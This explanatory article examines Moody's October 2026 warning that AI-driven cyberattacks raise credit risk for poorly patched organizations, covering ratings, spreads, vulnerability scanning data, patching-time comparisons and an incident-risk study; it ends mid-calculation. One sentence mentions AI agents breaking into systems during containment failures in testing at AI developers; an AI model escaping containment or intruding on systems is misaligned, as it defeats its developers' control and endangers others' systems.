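# Moody's Warning That AI Will Raise Borrowing Costs for Organizations With Weak Cyberdefenses

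## What Moody's warned of, and how credit ratings affect borrowing

Moody's Ratings, a division of Moody's Corporation, grades borrowers by how likely they are to repay their debts. On October 19, 2026, it published a report on artificial intelligence and cyberattacks, numbered PBC_1496241, in which its analysts predicted that AI will make attacks faster, more automated and more persistent. They concluded that organizations with weak patching practices, meaning those slow to fix known flaws in their software, face the greatest credit risk. Some news outlets reported this as a warning that weak cyberdefenses will raise borrowing costs. That claim goes further, because several things have to happen before an unfixed flaw raises an organization's interest costs.

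### The report of October 19

When Moody's wrote, the cost of computing and developers' restrictions on access to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, limited what criminals could do with AI on a large scale. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the analysts thought both barriers were likely to be temporary. Computing costs are falling, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are approaching the attacking abilities of frontier models, so criminals may soon not need a developer's permission. These two trends led Moody's to forecast increasingly automated and persistent attacks, according to TechTarget's *AI will drive up credit cost of weak cyberdefenses, says Moody's* (2026).

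Persistence matters because human intruders have limited time. A criminal crew that fails to get into one network has reason to move on to an easier one, while a program can keep probing for weeks at little extra cost. Moody's therefore warned that defenses built with human attackers in mind may not be enough, according to DIGIT's *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds* (2026).

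This part of the report is a forecast, and the analysts were fairly open about that. Their examples of AI agents breaking into systems came from containment failures during testing at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. They noted that nobody had publicly documented a criminal campaign of similar scale.

The October warning's claims about patching rest on measurements from February 2026. The main figure, a median of 87 days before a flaw that attackers are known to use is no longer visible, had already appeared in March in Moody's *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (2026). The outlook for AI was new in October. The analysts conceded that since February AI may have shortened the time attackers need, and that patching times may have changed too.

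Moody's expected the danger to be greater for some companies than for others. Companies with money can offset it by strengthening their defenses. Companies that patch poorly will probably fall further behind, especially if they run large networks, because each additional system that outsiders can reach may be missing a fix. Smaller and mid-sized companies could also become worth attacking as AI makes attacks cheaper and easier.

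Including that last group is a change of emphasis. In December 2024, CFO Dive reported that Moody's had said attackers were going after larger businesses because these could afford higher ransoms. The two statements are compatible, because a cheaper attack can be profitable even with a smaller ransom. An attacker makes money on average only if *p* × *R* exceeds *c*, where *p* is the probability of success, *R* is the ransom and *c* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that one attempt in twenty succeeds. If an attempt costs $20,000, only victims who would pay more than $400,000 are profitable targets. If AI lowers the cost to $2,000, the threshold drops to $40,000. Large companies would still be the most lucrative targets, but many small ones would become profitable too.

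Many firms of that size have never sold a bond and have no Moody's rating. The warning can still matter to them, but only through the banks that lend to them.

### Credit risk in the report, borrowing costs in the headlines

TechTarget's article opens with the claim, attributed to Moody's but in the reporter's words, that weak cyberdefenses will increasingly drive up organizations' borrowing costs. The sentences it quotes from the report about who stands to suffer refer to "the rising risk" and who will "fall further behind", but don't mention interest. Poireault used "credit risk" throughout, and DIGIT wrote of "financial risks".

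The French site LeMagIT repeated the stronger version. The summary of its article *Selon Moody's, l'IA va faire grimper le coût d'une mauvaise posture* (2026) says Moody's draws a direct link between weak cyber resilience and more expensive credit. (Cyber resilience is the ability to prevent attacks, keep operating through them, and recover quickly.) But this adds little independent support, because LeMagIT and TechTarget belong to the same publisher, the French article came out a day after the English one, and its summary closely follows TechTarget's subheading.

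So Moody's should be held to its claim about credit risk, which it defines as the risk that a borrower fails to meet its financial obligations when they fall due, together with the loss its creditors would then suffer. The agency says its ratings do not address market value or price volatility. A Moody's rating therefore doesn't measure what investors charge a company on a given day, although investors use ratings when they decide what to charge.

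Another rating agency, Korea Ratings of South Korea, has made the stronger claim, or something close to it, in its own name. Park (2026), in *Cyber risk gains ground in Korean financial firms' credit ratings*, reported that the agency considers cyberattacks capable of raising a financial firm's funding costs. That claim still concerns firms that attackers have already hit. In TechTarget's version, weak defenses alone raise borrowing costs, which requires stronger evidence.

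The October report is also research. It describes what Moody's analysts worry about and changes no one's rating. Moody's announces rating changes separately for each issuer. Its March report on software bugs carries a notice that the publication "does not announce a credit rating action", as do two later reports, *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), from April, and *Arms Race* (2026), a report on banks from May.

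### Issuers, ratings, outlooks and spreads

An issuer is an organization, such as a company, bank, university or city, that borrows by selling bonds or other debt. A rated issuer is one whose debt has a credit rating, which is a rating agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to repay in full and on time.

Moody's uses a scale of 21 grades that runs from Aaa, the safest, down through Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B, Caa and Ca to C. Most of the letter grades are subdivided by the numbers 1 to 3, with 1 the best. Each step on the scale is called a notch. In April 2026, for example, the network equipment maker Cisco was rated A1 and the telephone company Verizon was rated Baa1, three notches lower. Ivanti, a software company, was rated Caa1, nine notches below Verizon. Investors watch the boundary between Baa3 and Ba1 most closely. Debt rated Baa3 or above counts as investment grade, and some funds and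 insurers may hold little or no debt rated lower.

Moody's usually attaches an outlook to the grade, which indicates the direction the rating may move. In April, Fortinet, which makes security equipment, had the same Baa1 rating as Verizon, but Fortinet's outlook was positive and Verizon's was stable. A negative outlook is a warning that a downgrade may follow, though an agency can later withdraw the warning and leave the grade unchanged.

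Moody's describes its ratings as opinions of relative future credit risk, so a rating ranks an issuer against others. In principle, the ranking would stay the same if AI made every borrower more vulnerable by the same amount, though in practice agencies do lower many ratings at once in a bad enough year. The October report fits this approach, since its main prediction is that the gap between well-defended and badly defended organizations will grow.

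The credit spread is the interest a borrower pays above a nearly riskless rate, such as the yield on a government bond. Lenders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a government bond yields 4 percent and a company must offer 5.5 percent on a bond of the same length, the company's spread is 150 basis points.

Part of the spread compensates lenders for expected losses. Suppose lenders see a 1 percent chance that a company defaults within a year, and expect to lose 60 percent of their money if it does. Their expected loss is 0.01 × 0.60, or 0.6 percent a year, so they will want at least 60 basis points to cover it. They will normally want more, because they dislike uncertainty and some bonds are hard to sell quickly. Moody's lowers a rating when it sees more credit risk, and investors who agree ask for a wider spread. On $500 million of debt, each additional 20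 basis points costs the borrower $1 million a year.

Moody's discloses that most issuers of the debt it rates agreed to pay for the rating before it assigned one. This issuer-pays model gives an agency a commercial reason to avoid offending its customers, though Moody's says it maintains policies to protect the independence of its ratings. On cyber risk, Moody's also has the opposite incentive. The data on unpatched software come from its affiliate Bitsight Technologies, which sells cybersecurity ratings and analytics and benefits from warnings about weak patching. These interests don't show that the October report is wrong, but they are reasons to check its claims against evidence from other sources.

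### Vulnerabilities, patches and KEVs

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the program's makers never intended, such as run the attacker's own code on the machine. Most begin as mistakes. For example, a programmer may assume that users will type sensible things into a form, or misunderstand how two components fit together. Large business systems contain millions of lines of code, much of it taken from other projects, so a single mistake can turn up in thousands of organizations. Other weaknesses result from deliberate trade-offs. Moody's mentions loose default settings that make a product easier to use, and continued support for old, insecure systems.

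A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. After the maker publishes it, every organization that runs the software has to install it. This can be slow, because a company has to find each affected machine and check that the patch doesn't disrupt anything else the machine does. On a production line, it may also have to wait for a scheduled shutdown. Attackers can use the public notice about the flaw to learn where to look, so organizations need to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. AI now helps both attackers and defenders find flaws.

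No organization fixes every vulnerability, and few need to, because criminals use only a small fraction of them. By March 2026 the public catalog of disclosed vulnerabilities, maintained by the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, had more than 320,000 entries, nearly 48,000 of them added in 2025. Since 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a much shorter list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws it has credible evidence attackers have used. Moody's reported in April that this list had about 1,500 entries in February 2026, less than half a percent of the larger catalog, and had grown by about 20 a month during 2025. CISA marks roughly a fifth of the KEVs as used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data or systems and demand payment.

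The list is useful to credit analysts for two reasons. CISA includes only flaws with clear guidance on a remedy, so an organization with an old KEV on its network has usually neglected a fix it could have made. Scanners can also detect many of these flaws from the public internet without the owner's cooperation, which is how Moody's could check some 9,500 issuers and find that about 60 percent had at least one KEV in 2025. A listing shows that attackers have used the flaw against somebody, but not whether they have noticed a particular issuer.

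### The steps from weak defenses to dearer debt

Moody's has written several times that slow patching leaves an organization open to break-ins, and that break-ins can undermine creditworthiness by reducing revenue and adding costs. That is the first half of the argument. The headline claim about borrowing depends on every step in the following chain.

1. Organizations with weak defenses suffer more damaging attacks than others do, and AI adds to the number.
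2. The additional attacks cause larger losses.
3. The losses weaken an issuer's finances so much that the agency lowers its rating.
4. The lower rating makes the issuer's debt more expensive.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A company may leave a flaw open for a year without being attacked, and one that patches promptly may still lose its data to someone with a stolen password. A successful attack may cost little if the victim restores its systems from backups the same afternoon or an insurer pays. A heavy loss may not change the rating of a company with little debt and plenty of cash. A downgrade doesn't change the interest on fixed-rate bonds already sold unless their terms tie the rate to the rating, so it might barely affect a company that doesn't need to borrow for five years.

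Weak security could also raise an organization's borrowing costs before anyone attacks it. S&P Global Ratings, another large agency, assesses cyber risk management in its own right. Its *Your Three Minutes in Cyber Security* (2024) describes poor security as a sign of weak risk management, which could count against an organization in the agency's assessments. In May 2026, S&P's analysts published a report that Cybersecurity Dive described as connecting the risks of AI to rating agencies' decisions. Investors can also demand a wider spread without waiting for any agency.

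Each step from a cyberattack to higher borrowing costs can be plausible while the expected cost stays small, as another invented example shows. Suppose a company will sell $500 million of bonds next year and has a 10 percent chance of suffering a damaging attack before the sale. Suppose also that one such attack in ten leads to a one-notch downgrade, and that a notch adds 20 basis points to the interest rate, or $1 million a year. The company then has a 1 percent chance of paying the extra $1 million, so the expected cost is $10,000 a year. If AI doubled the chance of an attack and changed nothing else, the expected cost would rise to $20,000 a year, a tiny part of the budget of a company that size. However, the one company in fifty that was downgraded would pay the full $1 million every year until the bonds matured.

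## Measuring how exposed an organization looks from outside

To test Moody's warning on a particular borrower, an analyst first has to find out whether its defenses are weak. Lenders can rarely inspect a borrower's network from the inside, but they can examine the part that faces the internet, as attackers do. Moody's did this for about 9,500 issuers, using scans by its affiliate Bitsight. The results are good evidence of how many old and dangerous flaws an organization leaves visible from the internet, but much weaker evidence of how well it maintains its other systems.

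### How Moody's and Bitsight count flaws

The sample includes most of the companies and financial institutions that Moody's rates, and a large subset of its public finance and infrastructure issuers. For each issuer, Bitsight needs a list of assets, meaning machines or services that outsiders can reach. These assets make up the issuer's digital footprint and include IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), domains, hostnames and mobile apps.

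Bitsight scores each asset's importance on what it can observe from outside, such as web traffic and the kind of service on offer, and labels the highest-scoring assets critical. When Moody's compared the size of issuers' footprints in its April report, it counted only critical assets that the issuer controls directly. It left out systems that an issuer runs for its customers.

Bitsight then looks for known flaws on the assets. Such a scanner contacts a machine, reads the reply, and often infers from the software's name and version whether a flaw is present. In February 2026 Bitsight could track a little over 500 of the roughly 1,500 KEVs on CISA's list, or about 35 percent, as well as tens of thousands of other flaws. Many of the remaining KEVs probably can't be detected by any scanner from outside. Microsoft's products account for close to a quarter of the list, and Apple's and Adobe's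 also appear often, so many entries concern operating systems, browsers and everyday programs on employees' computers. Outside scans are better suited to firewalls, gateways and virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect from elsewhere. These systems must face the internet to work, and attackers can often exploit them without a password.

Moody's counts one instance each time a particular flaw turns up on a particular asset. A company that runs the same unpatched firewall software in six offices has six instances of one KEV.

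Moody's cannot see a company install a patch, so it infers the repair from the flaw's disappearance. It measures the time from when Bitsight first detects the flaw to when the flaw is no longer visible. A flaw counts as closed only after 15 days without a detection, so that a machine that is briefly offline isn't mistaken for a repaired one. If Bitsight first detected a flaw on March 1, last detected it on May 10 and found no trace of it through May 25, Moody's would record it as open for about 70 days. The rule is more cautious near the end of the data, where there has been less time for a flaw to reappear. A flaw that Bitsight observed within 60 days of its latest scans still counts as open unless there is more recent and explicit evidence of a fix.

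### How common old flaws are

Many of the 60 percent of issuers that had a KEV in 2025 had an old one. In a typical month, close to 40 percent of the whole sample had a KEV that had been visible for at least 45 days, and over a quarter had one visible for more than a year. Close to 10 percent had a ransomware-linked KEV that was more than 45 days old.

Moody's chose 45 days because attackers typically took 44 days to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw. By November, the typical time was 11 days, according to *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026).

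Issuers with at least one KEV had a median of 10 instances, and a quarter of them had more than 34. Some of these instances will be the same flaw repeated across many machines, which one well-organized update might remove.

The share of issuers with a known exploited vulnerability (KEV) at least 45 days old varied widely by sector. Universities and other educational institutions had the highest share, followed by telecommunications companies, media and entertainment firms, and makers of technology hardware. The monthly share was above 60 percent in all of these sectors, but below a third for banks, utilities, oil and gas companies, real estate firms, and regional and local governments in advanced economies. Moody's suggests several reasons for the differences, including stricter regulation in some sectors and old equipment in others. Some older industrial systems have no update available.

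Among advanced economies, Japan and Korea did worst, with more than half of issuers having an old known exploited vulnerability (KEV). In Japan the share was 85 percent for non-financial companies and 41 percent for financial institutions. In North America, the UK and the advanced economies of the EU and its neighbors, roughly a third of financial institutions had an old KEV. Australia and New Zealand had the lowest shares. Moody's attributes Japan's result partly to legacy systems and Australia's to close coordination by regulators, but the scans can't confirm these interpretations.

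The largest gap of all is between big and small footprints. Among the tenth of issuers with the most critical internet-facing systems, 78 percent had a KEV at least 45 days old in an average month. Among the tenth with the fewest, 7.2 percent did. It would be easy to conclude that large organizations are careless, but simple arithmetic could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that every asset has the same small probability *q* of carrying an old KEV, independently of the others. An organization with *n* assets then has at least one old KEV with probability

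1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is one in a thousand, an organization with 75 assets has a 7.2 percent chance of having an old KEV somewhere, and one with 1,500 assets has a 78 percent chance. The second organization's chance is higher only because it has twenty times as many assets, since both look after each asset equally well.

These asset counts are invented, but another of Moody's findings fits the explanation. Organizations with large footprints fixed KEVs about as fast as those with small ones, or faster, so their problem seems to be the number of systems they have to keep up with. That doesn't make them safe, since an attacker may need only one way in. But an analyst should judge how many openings a borrower has separately from whether it manages them worse than a similar organization would.

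Footprint size doesn't fully explain why exposure varies by country. Among the fifth of issuers with the largest footprints, Moody's found that those in Japan still had the highest exposure and those in Australia the lowest.

### How long organizations take to fix flaws

Moody's also measured remediation time, which is how long a flaw stays open. Its March report gave a median of 87 days for all KEVs, 59 days for KEVs used in ransomware attacks, and 107 days for flaws that are not KEVs. Issuers therefore tend to fix the flaws that attackers use first, and this pattern held within every sector. Banks did well on both remediation time and the share of issuers with old KEVs.

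Software companies had one of the shortest median times but a high share of issuers with old KEVs. This can happen because the median describes the middle of the distribution, while the share depends on the slowest cases. Moody's found that the share had the clearer relationship with later breaches, so the slowest cases probably matter more for credit purposes.

Flaws that go unfixed for a long time also dominate any list of flaws open on a given day. Suppose a security team faces ten new flaws a month, fixes nine of them in three days and leaves the tenth for a year. On an average day it has about 13 flaws open, and about 70 percent of those are more than three months old.

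*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) covers 1,293 customers of Detectify, a security company that tests internet-facing systems by sending working attack requests. Depending on the region, between 86 and 97 percent of the serious flaws open on the day of the snapshot had been open for more than 90 days. Zorz cautioned that this figure doesn't measure how fast teams usually patch.

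Detectify separately measured how quickly organizations fix flaws, and its results for public bodies look very different from Moody's. Its public-sector customers fixed only 8.3 percent of serious flaws within 90 days, the lowest share of five sectors, while regional and local governments were among Moody's least exposed issuers. Both results can be right, because Moody's checked whether an issuer had even one old KEV, which is less likely on a small network, while Detectify looked at a much broader set of flaws among its own customers. Still, the Moody's figure alone offers little comfort to an analyst who rates cities.

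The best-known outside check on patching is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on data from almost a hundred contributors. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) on their systems, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, these results cover more than 13,000 organizations, and the median number of KEVs an organization had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

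The gap between Verizon's 43 days and Moody's 87 doesn't show that rated issuers are about half as fast as everybody else. Verizon's figure presumably covers only the KEVs that organizations finished fixing, because a median over all KEVs could hardly be 43 days if only a quarter were fixed. Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, reports a third median, 9 days from detection to closure (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

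Much of the disagreement between estimates of patching time probably arises because they measure different things. If a company has a flaw on 100 machines, patches 90 of them in nine days and needs three months for the rest, the median machine is patched within nine days, but the full fix takes three months. An outside scanner might detect only the two or three machines that face the internet, and record patching times for those alone.

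| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | KEVs on rated issuers' internet-facing assets, from Bitsight's first detection until they disappear | Median of 87 days |
| Verizon | KEVs that an organization has fixed completely | 26 percent in 2025; median of 43 days |
| Abbasi | Single instances of KEVs in Qualys's records | Median of 9 days; 35 percent still open 28 days after CISA lists the flaw |
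| Zorz | Serious flaws open on one day among Detectify's customers | 86 to 97 percent more than 90 days old |

Verizon adds a trend to Moody's case. Moody's published one set of medians, which can't show whether patching is getting better or worse. In the Qualys data, the share of instances still open after 28 days rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, after two years of improvement. Abbasi blames the volume of instances. Over four years the number of KEV instances in the data grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and security teams closed more of them than ever but couldn't keep up. About 9 percent, or 47 million instances, had no near-term prospect of a fix. Qualys promotes automated patching, so it has an interest in concluding that people can't patch any faster, but Verizon's own figures also show patching getting worse.

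### Where the outside view misleads

Scanning firms sometimes attribute an asset to the wrong organization. Companies sell divisions, let domains lapse and rent cloud servers whose addresses later pass to someone else, and a scanner's records can be out of date. Universities' assets are especially hard to attribute because students' own devices share a network with the institution's systems. Moody's removes data that it can clearly identify as belonging to outside users, but acknowledges that this is harder in education than in telecommunications. Some of the flaws behind education's poor result may therefore be on machines that universities cannot patch.

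Bitsight can't look inside the network either. A company could have no visible flaws on its perimeter but hundreds of unpatched machines behind it, which an intruder would find after getting in by another route. Tod Beardsley, a former section chief at CISA who now works for the security company runZero, points out that 69 percent of the break-ins in Verizon's data began with something other than an exploited flaw, such as phishing or a stolen password. A scan for KEVs reveals little about a company's exposure to those methods.

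The limited view from outside can also make a borrower look less secure than it is. A visible flaw may be on a machine that holds nothing of value, or behind a protection that would stop the attack. Version numbers can also mislead, since some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number that the software displays.

The 87-day figure has errors in both directions. The count can start late, because Bitsight typically needs days or even weeks to work out how to detect a new flaw. Moody's therefore considers its comparison with attackers' speed very conservative. But the count starts at detection, when the flaw may not yet have been on CISA's list, so some of the 87 days may have passed before anyone knew that attackers were using it. The count may also end without a patch. A flaw disappears from view if the company switches the machine off or moves it behind a firewall, which is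 a real improvement, but also if the company merely blocks Bitsight's scanner.

The data also go out of date. The February data behind the October warning were ten months old by December. That may not matter much for a sector average, but it matters a great deal for a single borrower, because a company can fix its worst flaw in an afternoon or acquire a badly run competitor. Footprints also change quickly. Among US organizations that had used Detectify for at least a year, the number of verified domains grew by about 20 percent in 12 months.

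Almost everything Moody's has published about its issuers' patching comes from one supplier, its affiliate Bitsight. Verizon's report supports the general finding that organizations patch slowly, but it doesn't cover the same issuers, so it can't confirm the figures for a particular sector or country. An analyst who plans to rely on a Bitsight result for one borrower can reduce this problem by commissioning a scan from a second firm and letting the borrower dispute both results.

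### Checking one borrower

An analyst would first list the borrower's assets, using its annual report to identify subsidiaries and public registries to find many of the domains and addresses they use. The analyst would then ask a scanning firm to report every KEV instance on those assets, including which asset it is on and the dates it was first and last seen. The borrower would get a chance to correct the result.

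A hypothetical manufacturer has 1,200 internet-facing assets, and a scan finds 14 instances of known exploited vulnerabilities. The company shows that three are on servers of a division it sold last year and two are on machines a customer runs, which leaves nine. Six of these are the same VPN flaw, which CISA listed 12 days ago, in six offices. Two are on old web servers and have been open for 70 days. The last is on a forgotten test machine and has been open for 400 days.

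The manufacturer's nine KEV instances are just under Moody's median of 10 for issuers that have any. The VPN flaw is urgent, but at 12 days old it isn't evidence of neglect. The other three are more worrying because they put the manufacturer among the 40 percent of issuers with a KEV at least 45 days old. The test machine also puts it among the roughly one quarter with a KEV more than a year old.

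Most organizations with very large footprints have an old KEV somewhere, so the analyst needs a rate. Three old instances on 1,200 assets is 2.5 per thousand. Suppose that manufacturers of similar footprint in the same region average one per thousand, or 1.2 on 1,200 assets. The company has more than its peers, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. If old KEVs occur independently, a company exactly as careful as its peers would have three or more about one time in eight. The analyst would learn more from several months of scans and an explanation of how each flaw survived so long than from the count.

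CISA's deadlines provide a second standard, which doesn't depend on how badly the peers are doing. Moody's used CISA's guide of 21 days for most KEVs, with less time for those linked to ransomware. That guide is now out of date. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that sets federal agencies' deadlines according to four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the machine?
- Is the flaw a KEV?
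- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by a security company, lists the deadlines for fixing a vulnerability as three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. Even a known exploited vulnerability (KEV) on an internal machine that meets none of the other three conditions must be fixed within 14 days. A KEV that Bitsight can detect is by definition on a machine that outsiders can reach, so an agency would have 14 days at most, and often three. CISA can set a shorter deadline in an emergency. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported one such order on a Tuesday in October.

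The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, which have until December 7, 2026, to meet the new deadlines. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns against treating them as a schedule for every organization. An analyst can reasonably question a private borrower about a flaw left unfixed after 21 days, but missing a three-day deadline isn't a sign of poor management. The analyst should start counting when CISA lists the flaw, because the borrower could have known about it from then on.

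The order in which a borrower fixes flaws is as informative as how fast it fixes them. When CISA tried its four questions at one large agency, only 1 percent of the flaws fell into the three-day group, and more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. A company that fixes its few most dangerous flaws in days and leaves the rest for months may be safer than one that fixes flaws in the order they arrive.

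To find out, the analyst needs internal data. Few lenders can demand them from a company whose bonds they buy on the market, but a bank negotiating a loan can ask, and so can a rating agency in its meetings with management. Useful requests include:

- the share of the company's machines that its own scanners cover, because a low share makes every other figure unreliable
- all open KEV instances, inside the network as well as outside, grouped by the business service they could interrupt
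- the share of KEV instances fixed within 7, 28 and 43 days, which CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026* recommends that boards track
- a list of the flaws that the company has decided to leave open, with the reason, the name of whoever approved it and a date for review
- evidence that the company checked for intruders when it patched late, since a patch doesn't remove someone who is already inside

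The Verizon and Qualys figures give a rough standard for judging a borrower's answers. According to Verizon's report, as quoted by runZero, organizations at their best fix 30 to 40 percent of KEV instances in the first week after detection. A borrower that reports 95 percent may be exceptional, but more likely its scanners are missing machines or it counts only the ones that are easy to fix.

The list of flaws left open on purpose deserves particular attention because large companies often choose not to patch. *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,300 security leaders for Chainguard, which sells software security. At companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, 66 percent admitted leaving serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27 percent at companies with less than $250 million. The larger companies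 mostly said that patching would disrupt operations or that revenue-earning work came first. The smaller ones more often had trouble testing patches.

A company may reasonably leave a flaw on a machine that it will retire next month, provided that somebody made the choice and wrote it down. Detectify warns that companies can drift into accepting flaws simply because they have been open for so long. If the manufacturer in the example can produce a signed exception for its two web servers, with an extra firewall in front of them and a date for their replacement, the analyst has little to worry about there. The forgotten test machine is a greater concern because nobody decided to leave it open, and there may be others like it.

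## Estimating the chance of a damaging attack

Old flaws on forgotten machines matter to a lender only if they make a damaging attack more likely. Moody's has tested whether such flaws do by comparing whole sectors, and its sister company Moody's Analytics has compared individual companies. Both found more incidents where the visible defenses were weaker, but neither result gives a precise probability for one borrower.

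### Visible flaws and later incidents

For its April report, Moody's compared the share of issuers in each sector that had a KEV at least 45 days old in February 2024 with the share that had at least one cyber incident over the next two years. It counted an incident only if unauthorized access led to a confirmed data breach or a business disruption. Sectors with more old KEVs had more incidents on average. Regions followed the same pattern, and issuers in Japan and Korea had the highest incident rates.

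The average speed of repair had no clear relationship with breaches. Moody's attributes this to the few serious flaws that stay open for a long time. A company that fixes 95 flaws within a week and leaves five open for two years has a much shorter median repair time than one that takes 40 days to fix each flaw, but it is probably easier to break into.

The flaws were measured before the incidents, which helps Moody's case because the incidents can't have caused them. But a correlation across sectors may not hold among the companies within each sector. Suppose 60 of 100 telecommunications companies have an old KEV and 20 suffer an incident, while 30 of 100 utilities have an old KEV and 10 suffer an incident. Both rates are twice as high in telecommunications. Yet the telecommunications incidents could fall on 12 of the 60 companies with an old KEV and 8 of the 40 without one, which is 20 percent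 of each group. If the utilities' incidents were spread as evenly, a lender who already knew a company's sector would learn nothing more about its chance of an incident from whether it had an old KEV.

In that case, something else about telecommunications companies would explain their incidents. Size is the obvious candidate, since Moody's found that issuers with large footprints have more old KEVs and that larger entities have a disproportionate number of incidents. A researcher would need data on individual companies to separate the effect of size from that of old KEVs.

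### The 2023 study of individual companies

*The impact of cyber security management practices* (Caro Rincon and Ordóñez, 2023) analyzes monthly data on 2,571 public companies from January 2015 to March 2023. Both researchers work for Moody's Analytics, which sells financial data and models. Bitsight supplied its security rating of each company, from 250 to 900 (higher is better), and a list of publicly disclosed incidents drawn from news reports and regulatory records. When the researchers sorted the companies into fifths by rating, the worst-rated fifth had 2.6 times as many incidents as the best-rated fifth.

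They then estimated the probability of an incident with a logistic model, which allows for size and industry:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − 0.0028 × rating + 0.4928 × log of sales))

Here *a* stands for a constant plus adjustments for the industry and the time of year. The coefficients are easiest to read as effects on the odds, *P* / (1 − *P*), which are close to the probability when incidents are rare. A rating 100 points lower multiplies the odds by e^0.28, or about 1.3. Doubling a company's sales multiplies the odds by about 1.4, assuming natural logarithms. A company that doubled its sales would therefore have to raise its rating by about 120 points to keep its predicted risk unchanged.

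The link between security and incidents remains after the model allows for size and industry, which is the best evidence available for the first step of Moody's argument. The model is less useful for predicting which companies will be attacked. Its area under the curve is 0.80, which means that it gives a random case with an incident a higher probability than a random case without one 80 percent of the time. Caro Rincon and Ordóñez also call this figure "accuracy", which could mislead readers, but they acknowledge that the model raises many false alarms. If 70 of 1,000 companies were going to suffer an attack, a model of about this quality might flag 49 of them, but also about 230 of the other 930. A flagged company would then have a 17 percent chance of an attack, well above the average of 7 percent, but five out of six warnings would be false.

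The rating combines many measurements, and some tracked incidents better than others. Companies with fewer infected machines, more up-to-date desktop software and fewer insecure systems reported fewer incidents. Bitsight's grade for patching speed had no consistent relationship with incidents, which agrees with what Moody's found across sectors three years later.

The published model doesn't state a delay between the month of the rating and the month of the incident. If an attack quickly lowers a company's rating, for example because infected machines become visible from outside, part of the correlation reflects the attack's effect on the rating. The commercial interest that Moody's and Bitsight share also applies to this study. Stone reports in *European Cyber Risk is Rising* that Moody's announced a $250 million investment in Bitsight in 2021.

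### Share prices and default risk after an incident

The second half of the study concerns what incidents cost. Caro Rincon and Ordóñez had 3,824 incidents at 1,542 public companies. For each company they estimated how its shares normally moved with the regional stock market, using the previous 36 months, and projected that relationship forward. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the projected one. If the projection was a gain of 3 percent and the shares gained 1 percent, the abnormal return is −2 percent. Adding up the months gave these averages:

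| Severity of incident | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational (mostly internal disruptions with no loss of personal data) | −0.5% | −0.7% | −3.8% |
| Minor (personal data of up to 100 people) | −0.7% | −2.1% | −5.0% |
| Moderate to severe | −0.3% | −1.0% | −5.4% |

The first row of the table casts doubt on the size of the losses after a year. An internal disruption that exposes nobody's data should hardly reduce a company's value by 3.8 percent. The method might produce a loss of that size. If a company's shares beat the market by 0.3 percent a month for three years, the model projects that they will beat it by another 3.6 percent over the next 12 months. If they only match the market, the model records an abnormal loss of 3.6 percent even without an attack. The gap between the worst incidents and the harmless ones, about 1.6 percentage points,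 is probably a better guide to the damage. Results also varied widely, and more than 40 percent of the cases had better returns over the year than the model projected.

To get from share prices to credit risk, the researchers used Moody's Analytics' model of default. It assumes that a company defaults when the market value of its assets, *A*, falls below the debts it has to pay, *D*. The probability depends on how far away that point is:

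distance to default = [ln(*A* / *D*) + *μ* − *σ*² / 2] / *σ*

where *μ* is the expected growth of the assets and *σ* their volatility. A lower share price implies a lower *A*, so the distance shrinks and the probability of default rises. Caro Rincon and Ordóñez compared the probability implied by the actual share price with the one implied by the projected price. They reported an average increase of 0.18 percent after one month and 0.24 percent after 12.

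The study's wording doesn't make clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. A company with a 1 percent chance of default would move to 1.24 percent after a year in the first case, which a lender would notice, but only to 1.0024 percent in the second, which a lender would not. The average also covers only companies whose shares did worse than projected. The researchers argue that other market forces hid the damage at the rest, but such forces could just as well have caused some of the losses they counted. The result is therefore an estimate for the companies that fared worse, based on a model of share prices rather than a count of actual defaults or downgrades.

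Finance, healthcare and technology had the most incidents, but their average losses were smaller than those in real estate, tourism, and media and entertainment. An analyst who ranked borrowers only by the chance of an attack would miss this difference in losses.

### Base rates and repeat attacks

An analyst needs a base rate to convert a relative risk such as 2.6 into a probability. According to second-hand summaries of Moody's research, about 7 percent of rated issuers suffer an attack each year, and an issuer's risk is four to five times higher after its first attack. An analyst should check both figures, and especially the definition of an attack, against Moody's original report before relying on them.

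The 2023 study provides a rough check. If its 1,542 companies with incidents all belong to the sample of 2,571, 60 percent had at least one in a little over eight years, or about 10 to 11 percent a year, including harmless incidents. Only about 39 percent of the cases were moderate to severe. If the 7 percent figure includes trivial attacks in the same proportion, the rate for damaging ones is closer to 3 percent.

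At 7 percent a year, an issuer has a 93 percent chance of getting through any one year unharmed. If the years are independent, its chance of at least one attack in five years is

1 − 0.93⁵ = 0.30

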